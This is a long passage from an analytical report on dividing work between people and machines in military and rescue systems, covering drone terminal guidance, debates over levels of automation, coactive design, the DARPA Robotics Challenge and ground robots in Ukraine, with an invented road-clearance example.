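Such a pilot has much less attention to spare than an operator at a desk. Suppose flying and fighting take up 70% of the pilot's time, and each uncrewed jet takes up a seventh, as each drone over the forest did. The remaining 30% is enough for two jets, but only if the pilot never rests. In a dogfight the pilot may have no time for either jet, so both need a safe task that they can continue without instructions. The designer also has to decide whether the jets should switch to that task by themselves (adaptive automation) or wait for the pilot's order (adaptable automation).

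### When jamming cuts the link

On Ukraine's small attack drones, the allocation usually changes in flight because of the radio link, not the pilot's workload. A drone diving towards a vehicle may lose its signal behind trees or buildings, or as it approaches a jammer. A pilot who steers by video then loses the picture in the last seconds, when small corrections matter most.

In terminal guidance, software steers the aircraft during the last seconds of flight. The pilot still searches for the target, recognises it and chooses it. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen, the software compares each new camera picture with the previous ones to find the vehicle again, and steers to keep it in the middle of the view. It can do this without a signal from the pilot. The automation is adaptable because the pilot starts the handover, but the pilot can't take the steering back once the link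 is gone.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is an estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. The true gain must vary with the weather, the jamming, the pilot's skill and the type of target. Developers who sell guidance modules also have an interest in high figures.

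If the estimate is roughly right, terminal guidance saves pilots a lot of time without raising fan-out, since each pilot still flies one drone at a time. At a 15% hit rate, a pilot needs between six and seven drones on average for each hit, or about 44 minutes of flying if each flight lasts 400 seconds. At 75%, the average falls to 1.3 drones and about nine minutes, so the pilot achieves about five times as many hits per hour.

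A hit rate counts strikes on whatever the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong thing. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one, better guidance makes the mistake more likely to kill someone. The software can also lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and switch to a similar one nearby, after the link has gone and nobody can correct it. Marking the target earlier gives the drone more protection from jamming, but the pilot then has to choose from a smaller, less detailed picture, and the software has more time to make an error. A unit that sets the handover distance therefore has to weigh the chance of losing the link against the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, and the best distance will differ between an empty road and a village.

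## Designing for interdependence instead of dividing the work

Adaptive automation, plays and terminal guidance all let the allocation change during a mission, but the designer still treats each function as belonging to either the person or the machine. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and elsewhere want designers to start instead from interdependence, or what a person and a machine need from each other. For example, a pilot who marks a vehicle for an attack drone's guidance software relies on the software to keep tracking it, and the software will track the right vehicle only if the pilot marked the right one. A table of who steers at each moment doesn't show either dependency.

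### The 2018 dispute over levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on whether levels of automation were worth keeping. David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 ten-level taxonomy, wrote the lead article. He accepted that levels had predicted human performance inconsistently, and proposed to repair them by describing in much more detail how people respond at each level, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. The engineering publication EE World quotes several of the replies, and *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises others.

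| Author | Position | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaber | Levels are useful and need more detailed descriptions of human responses | More detailed levels still fail to predict how operators perform |
| Sheridan | Function allocation may never become a science, and designers will go on relying on experience, art and trial and error | A method makes correct predictions about new systems, whoever uses it |
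| Jamieson and Skraaning | The concept of levels is probably faulty | Levels correctly predict how expert crews perform in realistic work |
| Lee | "Who does what" is only one perspective, and designers should also map the network of people and machines around the automation | Designers who ask only who does what foresee the same problems |
| Endsley | The level is one of several choices that affect how well people oversee a machine | The level makes no difference once the other choices are the same |
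| Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich | Designers should analyse how people and machines depend on each other | Teams that do this analysis build systems no better than other teams do |

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote Kaber, a defender of levels of automation, as accepting that if researchers cannot connect levels to observed performance, the descriptions have "little import in terms of systems design". They then examined the four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students, along with their own study of nuclear operators. The correlation between the amount of automation and routine performance was −0.82 in one study, +1 in another and zero in the other three.

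That is poor support for a general rule. But only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, gives a figure for how well people took over after the automation failed. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on the promised gains in routine work than on the warning about taking over, and that warning matters more for a weapon.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe what happened when industries tried levels of automation. Several airlines told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. With experience, the airlines found that this didn't fit how pilots work, because they switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. At an oil-drilling workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone there found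 levels useful, and nobody said yes. That show of hands is weak evidence compared with the airlines' experience of using the idea in daily work.

*Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* reports that drivers are often confused about what their cars' automation can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Kaber wants more detail for designers, who have different needs from drivers, so both proposals could be right.

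Sheridan had long doubted that designers can ever allocate functions rationally. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a debate he organised on the question in 1997, in which Woods and Hancock, both critics of the Fitts list, argued that they can. Sheridan's own work partly supports them, because the calculation he published with Parasuraman in 2000 gives a rational answer for a single function when the designer knows the error rates and costs. His pessimism is more convincing for a whole system, where the functions affect each other and nobody knows most of the error rates and costs.

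Endsley's position is the easiest to defend because it relies least on levels of automation. *From Here to Autonomy* uses the term "automation conundrum" to mean that the out-of-the-loop problem worsens as automation becomes more reliable. In her model of oversight, a designer can respond by changing the level of automation, the display, or how the person interacts with the machine. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended a revised version of the existing model.

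Kaber later suggested using the rival methods in turn. A team would start with levels of automation to find feasible allocations, then analyse interdependence during detailed design and again with prototypes. This is sensible, but nobody has tested whether following the whole sequence produces a better system than using one method well.

### Five requirements for an allocation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a more practical approach in 2014. They listed five requirements that any allocation should meet, whatever method the designer used to choose it.

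Suppose a drone is delivering blood at night to a medic treating a casualty in a field. The first requirement is that the medic and the drone can each perform every task they are given. If the drone's camera cannot pick out a thin wire against grass, the drone should not have to check the landing spot for wires by itself.

The second requirement is that each person or machine can perform all of its functions together. The medic may be able to guide a drone to the ground, but not while using both hands to treat a wound. Feigh and Pritchett warn that automation can create short peaks in workload, often in an emergency, even when the average looks acceptable. They also want each person's functions to form a coherent role. Assigning people whatever the machines can't do tends to give them scattered jobs that share no information or common purpose.

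Third, the allocation must not require too much teamwork. Dividing the work creates new work, because the medic now has to tell the drone where to land, learn when it will arrive and report that the blood has arrived. A designer comparing allocations has to count these functions too, since they may cancel out the time saved.

Fourth, the allocation must suit how the work unfolds. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so each time the throttle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. The two functions look separate in a written allocation, and the problem appears only in a simulation or in flight.

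The fifth requirement is that designers choose the allocation deliberately and early. Once engineers have built the equipment, changing the allocation may cost so much that the organisation settles for new procedures and more training.

The second and third requirements improve on the Fitts list, which compares people and machines one ability at a time. But the requirements set no limit for "reasonable" teamwork, so two designers could agree that the medic has to answer three messages and still disagree about whether that is too many.

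### Answering for the machine's work

Authority is the power to carry out a function, and responsibility is accountability for its outcome. Feigh and Pritchett point out that designers usually allocate only authority. People stay responsible for what automation does unless engineers can show that it is safe in all foreseeable conditions. In 1985 Woods called this a double bind, because the person must answer for work they do not perform and may be unable to check.

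The Patriot director of 2003 was in this position when an Army board recommended reprimanding him over a missile that an automatic mode had fired. A more routine case might be an artillery officer who must make sure that no shell crosses the path of a friendly helicopter. Software compares each shell's trajectory with the flight plans and displays "clear". The officer then signs, and is accountable for the check that the software performed.

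Suppose the battery fires 40 missions in an hour, and properly checking each of the software's answers takes three minutes. Checking them all would take two hours, so the officer can check at most half and has to trust the software for the rest. If a helicopter crew changes its route by radio and nobody enters the change, the software will display "clear" and the officer will sign. An inquiry may then find that the officer trusted the system too much. Feigh and Pritchett object that investigators call such misplaced trust human error when the allocation of work caused it.

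They treat the mismatch as a source of extra work that the design should include. Whoever is responsible for the software's answer also has to monitor it, even if nobody has listed that task, and the designer should test whether they have time to do so. In this case the display could show when each flight plan was last updated, which might cut each check to 20 seconds and let the officer do all 40 in about 13 minutes. The army could also make the air controllers answerable for keeping the flight plans current. Both changes are fairer than making the officer sign for something they have no means of judging.

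### Coactive design

Coactive design is the most developed attempt to turn designing for interdependence into an engineering procedure. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argued that levels of autonomy are an incomplete model for designing teams of people and machines, and introduced the approach. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) developed it into a method.

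Designing for interdependence starts from capacity, which is everything an agent needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, energy and time. An agent that lacks any of these is dependent on others. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage such gaps in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot proceed without help, and soft if it can proceed but help would improve the result. Dividing the work reveals the hard dependencies, but a designer who stops there will probably miss the soft ones.

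Meeting one need can create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person who needs a guide dog to find the way then needs to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, sending the medic pictures from the drone would require a radio link and a screen, whose light might give away the medic's position.

The method asks designers to meet three requirements:

- observability, meaning that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what it knows about the task;
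- predictability, meaning that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them;
- directability, meaning that each party can influence what the other does.

Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* quotes a good example of predictability from an operator on IHMC's own robotics team. Some rival teams could only tell their robot's arm to move somewhere. IHMC's operators first placed a virtual arm in a picture of the robot's surroundings, watched the path the real arm would take, and approved it if nothing was in the way.

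To find out where a design needs these properties, the designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. The table splits the task into parts and has each party take a turn as the performer, with the other in support. On a four-step scale, the designer rates whether the performer can do it all, can do it all but not with full reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. On a second four-step scale, the designer rates whether the supporter could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, is required, or cannot help. Johnson and colleagues use colours for the ratings, but in words the blood delivery might look like this.

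| Part of the task | Drone performs, medic supports | Medic performs, drone supports | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the field | Drone can do it all; medic cannot help | Medic cannot do it | Arrival time on the medic's phone |
| Choose a landing spot | Drone is not fully reliable; medic could make it more reliable | Medic can do it all; drone could save time by suggesting spots | The proposed spot on the phone, and a way to move it |
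| Check the spot for wires | Drone can contribute but needs help; medic is required | Medic is not fully reliable in the dark; drone's pictures could make the check more reliable | Pictures from the drone, and a way to mark a wire |
| Land and release the blood | Drone is not fully reliable; medic could make it more reliable by watching for people | Medic cannot do it | The planned path before the descent, and a "stop" button |

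A designer using the Fitts list would pick the better performer in each row, which is the drone in the first and last rows and the medic in the middle two. The table leads to the same choices, but its last column also specifies what the phone's software must do. The arrival time and pictures provide observability, the proposed spot and planned path provide predictability, and the controls provide directability.

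The table also shows what happens if the medic is busy. The drone can choose the landing spot alone, though less reliably, but it cannot check for wires without help, so the delivery stops if the medic doesn't answer. A designer who notices this might let another soldier do the check, or have the drone hover above the height of any wire and lower the blood on a line.

The method has some of the weaknesses of earlier ones. Its ratings are judgements, and they depend on how finely the designer splits the task. The rating "not fully reliable" covers both a drone that fails once in 1,000 landings and one that fails once in ten. The table also grows quickly, and even a four-row task would need a third set of ratings if a pilot at the base joined in. But the method requires the designer to work out what each party needs from the other, which neither the Fitts list nor a scale of levels does.

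### The robotics competition

IHMC tried coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition to develop robots that could help after disasters. The first phase, in June 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Twenty-six teams from eight countries drove a simulated vehicle, crossed rough ground and connected a hose. IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in each of the three phases.

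Twenty-three teams competed in the 2015 final. Their robots had an hour to do eight jobs, such as getting out of a car, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. Only three teams completed all eight, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports. South Korea's KAIST won, IHMC came second, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue came third.

The virtual phase is better evidence for the method than the final, because every team used the same simulated robot and the result depended on software and operators. Results in the final also depended heavily on the robots' bodies, since KAIST's could kneel and roll on wheels while IHMC's had to walk everywhere on two legs.

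Even the virtual result doesn't separate the effect of coactive design from the team's other advantages. The people who devised the method were on the team, and IHMC also had experts in making robots walk. No other team had the same programmers but used a different design method. The results show that a team using coactive design can build an excellent system, but not that the method caused its success.

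Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, most of whom belonged to a rival team, found in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that operators in all the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They relied on teams' voluntary reports of their own mistakes. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a software bug that careful testing had missed. Good support for interdependence evidently did not prevent serious mistakes under time pressure.

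But the same study supports the general direction of IHMC's work. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but concluded that the operators were the main source of both the successes and the failures. They also concluded that improving the interaction between operator and robot would be the cheapest way to improve performance. Operators across the teams wanted to control their robots in several ways, from moving a single joint to choosing a whole task, and to switch quickly between them.

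The Robot Report says Tartan Rescue's method was similar to IHMC's. The team's leader explained it as a division of work by ability, as in the Fitts list, with the robot and its operator each taking the jobs that suit them best. A team can therefore build a robot that works closely with its operator while still thinking about who does what better.

### Seven myths about autonomous systems

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods made the broader case against autonomy as a goal in "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013). They wrote it soon after the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to stop using levels, and they agreed with the board. In their view, the following beliefs are false:

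1. Autonomy has a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Some systems are autonomous, without qualification.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

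They answer the first belief by distinguishing self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A buyer who asks for "more autonomy" could get a supply truck that can drive itself safely but must get permission at every junction, which wastes its ability. The buyer could also get one that is free to choose any road but cannot recognise a flooded one, and so has more freedom than it can handle.

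The third and fourth beliefs fail for a related reason. A machine's ability depends on the task and the surroundings, so the same truck may be self-sufficient on a dry road but not in a flood. The objection to the sixth belief is the substitution argument, that handing over a function changes the work that remains. Even if a machine is reliable enough to work alone for hours, people still have to give it goals, understand what it has done and handle whatever it cannot.

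The case against the fifth belief is persuasive for long missions but incomplete for short ones. When jamming cuts the link to an attack drone 12 seconds before impact, the pilot can neither observe nor direct it. The drone still depends on the pilot's earlier choice of target, as Bradshaw and his co-authors could reply, but for those 12 seconds the pilot can rely only on its predictability. The designer therefore has to make the software predictable enough for the pilot to give up control. The seventh belief is easier to argue against than it looks, since few planners would claim that full autonomy is always desirable.

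### Teammate or tool?

Human-autonomy teaming is now the common name for designing people and machines to work as a team. The US National Academies reviewed it for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee that Endsley chaired. The committee expected AI systems to keep needing people, because the systems are brittle in unfamiliar conditions, perceive the world imperfectly, can have hidden biases and do not understand cause and effect. It recommended designing and testing human-AI teams as a whole, and wanted people to remain in charge of them.

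Critics think "teammate" is the wrong word. In 2007 Groom and Nass argued that robots lack qualities people need in a teammate, such as a sense of self and the ability to put the group's goals before their own. Feigh and Pritchett observe that automation cannot take responsibility, doesn't worry about consequences and feels no shame at letting others down. A soldier who thinks of a robot as a comrade may expect it to notice an ambush that its sensors can't detect.

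The objection is right about the word, but it barely weakens the design method. An engineer can require a drone to display its planned path and obey a "stop" button without thinking of it as a comrade. Jamieson and Skraaning make a related point, warning designers against fixing on any single idea, including teamwork and trust.

The evidence that observability helps is fairly good. In a 2024 review of experiments, Van de Merwe and colleagues found that people who can see an aid's reasoning often have better situation awareness and perform better. The evidence that simply pairing people with machines works well is much weaker. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide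 between options. Many of these experiments merely showed a person the AI's answer, so they tested adding a machine to a person's job rather than coactive design.

A 2025 study, "The Cybernetic Teammate", was more encouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. Individuals with the model did about as well as pairs without it. This doesn't settle the argument over the word "teammate", because the participants typed requests and read the answers, as people also do with a tool. The tasks also didn't require anyone to decide within seconds whether to fire.

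The US Air Force came closer to that situation in trials that began in 2025. Battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets, worked with and without software that proposes plans. After one trial, the Air Force reported that the software responded in under ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as people alone. A general involved in the work said in September 2025 that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that the best software's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, but this compares the best of several programs with typical human teams.

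The number of options matters less than whether someone can check them. If a team working by hand considers five plans, software that produces 30 times as many gives an officer 150 to check, which takes 50 minutes at 20 seconds each. The officer will therefore look only at the few plans the software ranks highest, and needs to see the reasons for their ranking and the assumptions used about fuel, weather and the enemy.

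## Ground robots in hazardous missions, with one allocation worked through

A ground robot carrying blood to a medic may meet a ditch, a fallen tree or a mine that a drone could fly over. Armies use ground robots for some of their most dangerous jobs, but people still steer most of these robots by watching video.

### Why driving off-road is harder than flying

In the drone simulations that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, the computer always kept the aircraft flying steadily, so operators could concentrate on routes and targets. On the ground, even keeping a vehicle upright and moving is hard to automate. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale test vehicle, explains that rocks, roots, ruts, slopes and vegetation affect both where a vehicle can go and how it responds to steering and throttle. Tall grass and a low wall may also produce similar readings on a distance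 sensor, although a vehicle can drive through the grass.

*Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) quotes a US Army research director who had no sensor that could tell a small puddle from one eight feet deep. A general on the same project added that human drivers instinctively shift to a lower gear in soft sand, and that robots would have to develop the same sensitivity.

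Vehicles have improved since then. AlphaTruck drives itself off-road at 6 to 10 metres per second with all its computing on board. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports tests of a full-size military buggy that steered itself over rough ground. But the researchers had given its software a three-dimensional map of the terrain and obstacles, and its only sensor was a positioning unit. A safety driver sat in the vehicle, and the researchers recorded each run as a success or a takeover. Such tests are good evidence that software can control a vehicle on mapped ground, but little evidence that it can do so on ground that has changed since it was mapped, such as a road recently cratered by artillery.

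Radio links are also worse near the ground. A robot in a ditch lacks the clear line to its operator's antenna that a drone at 100 metres often has. A designer can't solve this by putting the computer somewhere safer and sending it the pictures, because the robot then depends on the same link. Satellite positioning can also fail under trees or jamming. Ground robots have the advantage over aircraft that they can stop and wait for hours.

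This leaves people to judge the ground, find a way round obstacles, free the robot when it gets stuck and decide what happens if it loses contact.

### Bomb disposal, mine clearance and convoys

Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, drove a Talon robot daily in Afghanistan in 2013. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, he describes spending nearly forty minutes moving it down a shallow ravine towards one suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none showed what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched between the views and tried to work out the shape of the ground. Meanwhile, the rest of the team and the soldiers guarding them sat exposed.

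The robot went in the technician's place, but people did all the steering, recognising and deciding. When buildings or ditches blocked the radio signal, the team leader had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand, which the robot was there to prevent. Rivero calls this signal loss the most common cause of mission failure for his team.

Mine clearance can be easier to automate because a machine that beats or rolls the ground sets off or breaks up the mines it hits, so neither the machine nor its operator has to classify each one and choose a response. People still decide where the lane should go, steer the machine and judge whether the ground is safe enough to use. Rivero reports that the Zmiy, a Ukrainian demining robot that costs about $20,000, clears 7,000 square metres a day and can keep up with an infantry assault at 4 kilometres per hour. If it clears a strip 2 metres wide, it covers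 3.5 kilometres a day, which would take less than an hour at that speed. The two figures therefore probably apply to different jobs, a thorough clearance and a quick passage through a minefield.

In convoy following, a person drives the first truck, choosing the route and judging the ground, while software steers the other trucks along the same path and keeps them at a set distance. This is much easier for the software than driving across country alone, because the ground has just held the weight of a heavy truck. If five trucks normally carry two people each, convoy following exposes two people to danger instead of ten.

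But those two are in the truck most likely to hit a mine. Putting an uncrewed truck in front would protect them, but the software would lose the human driver's judgement of the ground. A commander worried mainly about ambushes might accept a crewed lead truck, while one worried about mines should first send a clearance robot down the road.

### The US Army's trials

The Army tried a more ambitious arrangement with armed scout robots. In a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, it used twelve soldiers, six in each of two modified Bradley armoured vehicles, to control four robots. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) describes a second trial at Fort Hood, Texas, with six control vehicles and twelve robots.

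Both trials had two robots for every control vehicle, but the ratio of people to vehicles is less impressive. The Army concluded from the first trial that two people could run a crewed fighting vehicle by themselves, though the work strained them over long periods. If two of the six soldiers did that, that left four to operate two robots, or two per robot.

Soldiers at Fort Carson could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, though the range was shorter in dense forest. According to Lacdan, one sergeant complained that he could not see down steep slopes, so a robot might overturn. Another said the two-person crew could handle the extra work, but found the pace of operating with all-round cameras frenetic. The general who called the robots' ability to spot enemy positions exceptional was also responsible for the project. Aliotta lists three technologies that the Army thought had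 to mature first: a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement.

Neither account reports how often soldiers had to take over from the driving software, although that rate largely determines how many operators a force needs. Suppose a robot on a good track travels at 15 kilometres per hour and needs a minute of help every 500 metres. It drives for two minutes between interventions, and the basic fan-out formula gives three robots per operator. If it needs the same help every 100 metres in a wood, it drives for only 24 seconds between interventions and fan-out falls to 1.4, so one operator could supervise only one robot.

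In 2022 the Army hoped to field the final version as early as 2028. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that the programme stalled over cost or survivability, as Future Combat Systems had before it. The Army has since set up an office, Mission Autonomy, to combine existing systems. Its priorities include resupply and casualty evacuation.

### Ukraine's robots under fire

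Ukraine uses ground robots on a far larger scale. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly figures from DELTA, the armed forces' battle-management system. Robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, or about 800 a day. By the summer, the Defence Ministry had ordered more than 22,000 robots that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

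These are official figures, and units that complete missions earn points they can exchange for equipment. Another system checks the claims, which should limit false reports, but the points still give units a reason to prefer missions they expect to complete.

Ground robots mostly carry things. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, supply and evacuation make up about 95% of their tasks. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms along a road that Russian drones are watching, while people load it, choose the route and steer. Bidochko says each additional drone generally needs another operator, and that most systems sold as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's guess, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

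Steering a ground robot can take all day. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk drove about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier. The trip took 12 hours, at an average of 2 kilometres per hour. A drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Crews switch between ordinary radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, depending on distance and jamming. If they lose video, the robot can get stuck in a crater or be left standing on an open road.

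Losses are heavy, though nobody has published a reliable rate. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes destroyed robots littering the supply roads into the city of Kostyantynivka. A manufacturer said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. The average unit with ground robots ran about two missions a day in May 2026, so that brigade was either unusually busy or losing most of the robots it sent out.

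Evacuation seems especially difficult. A deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade told the Kyiv Independent that robots failed to reach the wounded in four out of five attempts, according to an Ars Technica article republished by SoylentNews. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before the seventh brought him back. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, six failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time, so a unit that plans such rescues needs a stock of robots.

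Commanders also report much more encouraging figures. Lisunova, in *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive*, quotes a unit commander who says robots carried out 90% of casualty evacuations during stages of one offensive. Both claims could be true, because the 90% is a share of evacuations and doesn't measure how many attempts each one took. London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* reports that another unit's robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. It rightly adds that these totals don't show how well the robots survive, since the unit did not disclose how many it used.

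The counts of Russian losses are no more reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that claim alongside the General Staff's own lower tally of 3,213 since 2022. Part of the difference may be that some robots were hit but not destroyed.

Ukrainian officials' best-known claim is that ground robots cut casualties by up to 30%. Rivero presents this as a reported result, but Bidochko traces a figure of the same size to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots support. If the two figures are the same, the claim is based on a forecast rather than on observed casualties.

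Assaults are harder to hand over to robots than supply runs because an assault robot meets an enemy who reacts to it. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. He doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might get through. Even if they do, sending more robots doesn't solve the problem of steering them under attack.

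### One road, three ways to divide the work

Ground robots increasingly work alongside small drones. According to Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), Ukraine used dozens of both in a December 2024 assault near the village of Lyptsi, where the ground robots' jobs included surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire. A US Army assessment of the assault recommended pairing ground robots with drones and giving engineers robots for breaching obstacles.

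An invented mission shows how the allocation methods would divide such work. An engineer team has to open one kilometre of dirt road where patrols have seen disturbed earth. The team has a tracked robot with cameras, a metal detector and an arm that can carry a small explosive charge. It also has a small drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team leader, a robot operator and a drone operator work from 800 metres away. Software can drive the robot between points on a map and suggest what an object might be.

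The table's Fitts column compares the machines with a trained person on the road, using present-day abilities instead of those of 1951. The next column gives the main stage of automation and its level. The last column records what the people and the machines need from each other.

**Illustration only: the mission and all the allocations are invented.**

| Function | Fitts list | Stage and level | Interdependence analysis |
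|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | Person, who can judge where an enemy would hide a bomb | Deciding, moderate: software proposes routes and the leader picks one | Leader plans; drone supplies fresh pictures, and software shows where the radio signal will be weak |
| Drive | Person, who feels the ground and improvises | Acting, high: software follows the route and the operator can stop it | Robot drives; drone shows the ground in front of the tracks; operator takes over at ruts |
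| Detect an object | Machine, which can sense buried metal and heat | Acquiring information, moderate: software highlights objects and hides nothing | Robot and drone search; operator can mark any spot for a second look |
| Classify it | Person, who can use the surroundings as clues | Analysing information, moderate: software suggests a label and a confidence score | Operator judges first and then sees the software's label; robot and drone supply views from several sides |
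| Choose a response | Person, by judgement | Deciding, low: leader chooses without a recommendation | Leader chooses; software shows what the arm can reach and how far fragments could fly |
| Place the charge | Person, whose hands are more deft | Acting, low: operator guides the arm | Operator previews the arm's path and then guides it; drone gives a side view |
| Confirm the road is clear | Machine, which repeats a search without getting bored | Analysing information, moderate: software flags anything left and the operator checks | Robot searches again; leader declares the road open, using a map of the places the sensors missed |
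| Recover after link loss | Person, who improvises | All four stages, high: robot acts without approval | Robot follows a plan that the operator set beforehand; drone moves to relay the signal |

The three methods agree that the team leader should choose the response, and the leader will have to answer for that decision if a truck hits a bomb. All three rely on machines for most of the detection. Their answers on confirming the road look similar but have different consequences. The Fitts list favours the machine because searching is repetitive. But a metal detector that missed a plastic mine the first time will probably miss it again, so a second pass with the same sensor adds little. A designer who has listed what the leader needs would send the drone's thermal camera instead, or at least mark the stretches where no sensor worked.

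### Who classifies the object

The Fitts list assigns classification to a person because someone standing on the road can take in the whole scene, including details such as a cut branch, a fresh footprint or a wire leading to a wall. In this mission, though, the person is 800 metres away, looking at a screen. Rivero, with years of training, had trouble working out the shape of the ground from his robot's four cameras. The software should therefore be compared with an operator who has the same pictures, and it might well be better at classifying common types of mine.

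Choosing a level of automation means deciding what the software may do with its answer, a question the Fitts list does not raise. Suppose the kilometre contains 30 suspicious objects, two of which are bombs. At two minutes each, the operator needs an hour for all of them. If the software were allowed to dismiss the 20 objects it rated safest, the operator would save 40 minutes. But if it wrongly dismissed one bomb in 50, the team would leave a bomb behind for every 25 kilometres of road, while saving about 17 hours of the operator's time over that distance.

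Most commanders would probably spend the 17 hours, unless the operator missed as many. A single level of automation for classification doesn't express this well. A better rule is that the software may add an object to the list by itself, but only a person may remove one.

The interdependence analysis adds two practical requirements. The operator should record a judgement before seeing the software's label, so that the label doesn't influence it. The operator also needs a view from another side, which the drone can provide, though this uses some time and battery power. Of the three methods, this one is the most useful for classification, because a better picture helps whether the operator or the software makes the final decision.

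### When the link fails

The Fitts list gives its worst answer here. People do improvise well, but the operator cannot improvise through a dead radio. A high level of automation is at least possible, but the word "high" doesn't tell a programmer what the robot should do. That depends on what it was doing when the signal stopped:

- If it was driving, it can back up along its own tracks, where the ground has already borne its weight.
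- If it was inspecting an object, it should stay still, because turning on the spot could set the object off.
- If it was carrying the charge, it must not bring the charge back towards the team, and losing the signal must never fire it.
- If it had already placed the charge, it can back away and leave the firing until the team regains contact.

A designer who asks what the operator needs to predict will produce something like this list. If everyone knows that the robot stays where it is while holding a charge, nobody will walk round the bend expecting to meet it coming back without it.

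In the analysis, the drone can also climb above the trees and relay the signal, so a mission that would otherwise fail might only pause for a few seconds. This would help when hills or buildings block the signal, but not when a jammer blocks the drone's link as well.

The right plan also depends on the enemy. On a quiet road the robot can stand still until somebody restores the link, but a stationary robot on a Ukrainian supply route is an easy target, so a crew might prefer it to continue unsupervised to the next patch of cover. Bidochko lists navigation without satellites and the ability to continue or return after losing contact among Ukraine's current priorities for autonomy.

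### What changes when nobody has to be on the road

In the Fitts column, a person drives the vehicle and works beside the bomb, because a person does both jobs better. Few commanders would accept that allocation, and simple arithmetic shows why.

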